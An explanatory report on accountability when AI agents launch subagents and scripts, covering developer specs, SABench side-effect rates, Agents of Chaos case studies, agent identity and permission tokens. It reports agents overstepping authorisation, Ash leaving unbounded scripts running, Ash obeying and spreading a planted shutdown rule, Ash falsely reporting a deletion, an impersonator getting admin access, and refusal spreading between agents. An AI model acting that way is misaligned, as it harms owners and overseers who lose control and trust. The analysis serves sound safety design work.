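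Isolated contexts keep subagents focused, but warnings are easily lost. Suppose the firm tells the first AI that the partner's folder is off limits. The cleaning agent learns this only if the first AI repeats it or the standing instructions include it. Information can also be lost when the cleaning agent reports back. If it returns only a short summary, such as "unused data removed, bill reduced", the first AI may never learn about the nightly script.

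Creators often pass permissions to subagents more freely than they pass on warnings. Tomašev and colleagues found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to limit an agent to some of a tool's functions, such as reading files. A creator that wants a subagent to look for unused files may therefore also give it the power to delete them, unless the product or the storage system adds its own limit.

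### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, including when they direct subagents. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, "operators" (usually businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Whether a party counts as an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, so an AI can be either. A Claude model that directs subagents is their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information rather than instructions.

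Under this rule, the cleaning agent should treat the first AI much as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager. It can follow an unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, but should be more careful as the potential harm grows. Deleting unused files has an obvious business purpose, so the cleaning agent would probably go ahead.

The first AI has no such duty to obey the cleaning agent. If the cleaning agent's report ends with a demand for access to the payroll folder, the first AI can ignore the demand. This helps protect the first AI when a subagent has read something malicious and passes it on. It does little about the creator's own mistakes, because the subagent has good reason to trust its creator.

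Businesses that become operators accept Anthropic's usage policies, and in doing so take responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. A Claude model acting as an operator can't accept responsibility in that sense, so the responsibility presumably stays with the firm. Anthropic also wants Claude to pause or stop if Anthropic genuinely asks it to, even if Claude disagrees. But pausing the first AI would not stop the cleaning agent unless somebody passed the request on.

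OpenAI's equivalent document is the *Model Spec*. The overview of the October 2025 edition lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, and the partner would be one of those others. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm under the new edition includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

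Launching an agent is an action, so a natural reading of that standard covers whatever the agent will predictably do. Whether a harm counts as predictable depends on how broadly one describes it, as with the legal test of reasonable foreseeability.

These rules fit successors less well. The first AI is the cleaning agent's operator because it directs the agent by sending it messages. It would influence a successor through training data or code, perhaps months before anyone sent the successor a message. The wording about foreseeable consequences could still apply to that work, but it is much harder to foresee the effects of a few changes to a training set than the effects of an instruction to delete files.

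### Side effects in office tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* measured how often models overstep their instructions in ordinary work, using SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user authorised. A program replays every change the model made and flags any not on the list, except minor bookkeeping. Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

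| Type of task | Example of an unauthorised action | Tasks | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two emails match the description, and the model forwards one without asking | 45 | 38.8% |
| Overreach | The model answers a customer and also comments on an internal ticket | 52 | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | The model replies to an older or similar-looking email | 51 | 7.8% |
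| Cascade harm | The model moves a meeting and also sends unrequested invitations to outside partners | 53 | 6.5% |
| All tasks | | 201 | 15.2% |

The models did badly on ambiguous requests even though they were instructed to ask a question instead of guessing. Asking may help less in a chain of delegation, because a subagent would normally ask its creator, which may not know the answer either.

The cascade tasks seem closest to the problem of created agents, and they had the lowest rate, about 38 of 583 runs. But the program stops at the unauthorised invitation and doesn't follow what the outside partners do when they receive it. Every run also used a single model, so SABench doesn't measure delegation.

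Even a low rate can matter when a creator launches many agents. If each of ten subagents had an independent 6.5 percent chance of taking an unauthorised action, the chance that at least one did would be 49 percent. This probably overstates the risk in everyday work, since the designers built a trap into every task. The test also counts breaches of authorisation, however trivial, and doesn't measure the harm they cause.

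Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent also included an unauthorised action. A creator that checks only whether its subagent finished the job would miss all of these. Models overstepped in 21 to 22 percent of runs when the target was part of a series or thread, or had related records in other tools, compared with 9 to 11 percent in the other workspace settings. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the differences between kinds of task are likely to stay relevant longer than the rates themselves.

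### Agents that set off other agents

The best evidence so far on agents that affect one another is a set of case studies. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model memory, a command line and messaging accounts. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

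People started most of what the OpenClaw agents did during the study. OpenClaw lets an agent act without a new request, through a check-in every 30 minutes and scheduled jobs, but both often failed, and the agents rarely used them for long-term work unless someone told them to.

In a case closely resembling the nightly script, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time into a file and watch whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to stop. It then offered to build a larger version and left the first two scripts running.

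So Ash could foresee the problem when someone asked, but had not raised it before launching the scripts. This is one incident, and in an earlier trial Ash had watched some files for about three minutes and then sensibly stopped. Still, the incident suggests an easy precaution of making a creator answer "what happens if nobody stops this?" before it launches anything.

In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), a small number for that length of time. The greater concern is that Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

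Rules can also spread from agent to agent. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added a "holiday" on which Ash should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash tried to do this. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

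Caution spread in a similar way between two other agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher had asked each to move a file, and only Mira agreed. When they read each other's summaries, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira decided to stop complying. The two cases show that an agent can pick up a harmful or useful rule from another agent without its owner's involvement, but they don't show how often a limit stays intact when passed on.

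Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They mostly raise questions about responsibility. In one case, the agent Ash wiped its owner's local email setup at another person's request. They ask whether the fault lay with that person, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers or the model's developer, but do not answer.

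The researchers could trace the "constitution" to its source because one of them had planted it. Outsiders would have found that harder, and even the researchers made mistakes. Before the nine-day test, they had seen two agents in what looked like an endless exchange, and the owner shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages and keeping the conversation going, so it would have been wrong to blame the agents for prolonging it.

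### Which agent was it?

An investigator first has to know which agent acted and for whom, and names are poor evidence. In one test, a researcher changed their display name to that of the owner of an AI agent called Ash. In the original channel, Ash noticed the trick because it could see that the account's permanent ID belonged to someone else. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the new name, and the researcher got it to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

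A digital signature is harder to fake, but it proves only that someone held the right key. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a key doesn't show who was operating the agent or whether the agent was running the code it was supposed to. Their system checks the owner's biometric data, such as a fingerprint, before the agent will work, and identifies the agent by a cryptographic summary of its program. The agent can then prove that it ran the registered program without revealing the code. Their prototype verified these proofs within milliseconds.

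*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity for AI agents with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how it normally behaves, a cryptographic identifier, and a delegation that ties the agent's actions to a responsible person. The delegation limits what the agent may do and for how long. The behavioural record is meant to detect anyone who registers one model and secretly runs another.

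A thousand copies of the cleaning agent have identical code and so the same fingerprint, which means an investigator also needs an identifier for each running copy. A script that an agent writes itself, such as the nightly script, is a new program with a new fingerprint, so somebody has to register it on the day the agent writes it. Blycha and colleagues' legal register has a similar requirement for new agents. Even a correctly registered cleaning agent, running exactly the code it should, can still delete the partner's records.

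### Permissions that shrink at each step

Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A has an agreement with B but none with C, and may be unable to monitor C. B may want to hide C, as a business might hide its supplier from a customer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work. A then assesses whether B is good at monitoring, perhaps by relying on a trusted outsider's certification of B's methods.

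The weak point is the agent's own report of what it did, which can be false. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a secret email, but Ash's owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. A signature on that report would have proved only who made the false statement, so the record should come from the system where the action happened whenever possible.

Tomašev and colleagues also want permissions to narrow with each delegation, so that an agent passes on only the access the smaller task needs. They propose a "delegation capability token", a digital pass that carries its own limits, such as read-only access to one folder. Each agent in the chain can add further limits before passing the token on. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system can cancel the tokens along the whole chain.

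Common standards supported little of this when they were reviewed. MCP makes it easy to log which tools an agent called and what the tools returned, but not why the agent called them. A2A, a standard for communication between agents, accepts a task as finished when the agent marks it finished, and has no standard place for a chain of signatures. AP2, a payment standard, records signed permission to spend money, and a spending limit can cap some losses. That would not have helped the partner, whose 100 units were lost through a deletion, not a payment.

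Nobody can expect the person at the top of a long chain to inspect the fifth agent down. The paper therefore proposes "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority.

An AI has no money, so its accepting liability means something only if a company or an insurer will pay. Stopping to ask is more practical for the cleaning agent. The paper recommends stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. A firebreak before permanent deletion would have made the agent ask someone at the firm before deleting the partner's folder. But if the firm receives forty such requests a day, its staff will start approving them unread. They would then take the blame for decisions they never really made, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues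 also discuss.

### One record for the storage example

Suppose the firm's storage system accepts only limited passes of this kind and logs each one. The details below are invented.

| Entry | Who authorised whom | Task | Access | Expires | May launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (day 0) | The firm authorised the first AI | Cut the storage bill | Read, move and delete in every folder | Day 90 | Agents and tools, two levels deep |
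| 2 (day 0) | The first AI authorised the cleaning agent | Delete data that nobody needs | Read and delete in every folder except payroll | Day 60 | Tools only |
| 3 (day 1) | The cleaning agent authorised the script | Every night, delete files unopened for 365 days | Delete such files in the same folders | Day 60 | Nothing |

At 2 a.m. on day 30, the storage system logs that the script, using the pass in entry 3, deleted the partner's folder. An investigator who arrives that morning should first cancel the pass, because the script is due to run for another 30 days. Both AIs have finished their work, so without the log, it might be that nobody would know there was a pass to cancel.

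The investigator can then follow the entries back from the script to the firm. Nobody exceeded their access, so the cause was neither a break-in nor a disobedient agent. The firm had given the first AI access to every folder, and the first AI excluded payroll but not the partner's folder.

In entry 2 the cleaning agent was to delete data "that nobody needs", but in entry 3 this has become data that nobody has opened for a year. A file can go unopened for a year and still be needed, and the partner's records were the kind of file that people keep for years and rarely open. They reached 365 days unopened on day 30, which explains the date. For methods that identify the agent at fault from the record of a failed task, the cleaning agent would be a clear candidate because it chose the one-year rule.

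The limits could also have prevented the loss. If entry 2 had expired on day 7, entry 3 would have had to expire by then too, and the storage system would have refused the script after that. The bill might have risen again, but the firm could have checked what the script had deleted so far and then renewed the permission.

The record doesn't show what the first AI could have foreseen. It may have read an email on day 0 saying that the partner needed the folder for an audit, or it may have seen nothing that mentioned the partner. The three entries would be identical either way, although the first AI looks much more blameworthy if it had read the email. To determine which happened, the investigator needs to know what each agent had read when it decided. Tomašev and colleagues describe more detailed monitoring that could include an agent's written reasoning, but they caution that such reasoning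 doesn't always match what goes on inside the model. Detailed logs may also contain the private data of people unconnected to the case.

The record also doesn't cover agents launched outside the system. If the cleaning agent had found an administrator's password in an old file and put that in the script instead of requesting a pass, the log would show the administrator deleting the folder at 2 a.m., and the chain of entries would end with the cleaning agent. Ash also launched its background scripts outside any such system, since it had a command line and needed nobody's permission to start them. The storage system could block deletions made with the password by requiring a pass for every deletion, even from administrators. It still could not detect an email from the first AI asking an employee to tidy up the shared folders by hand.
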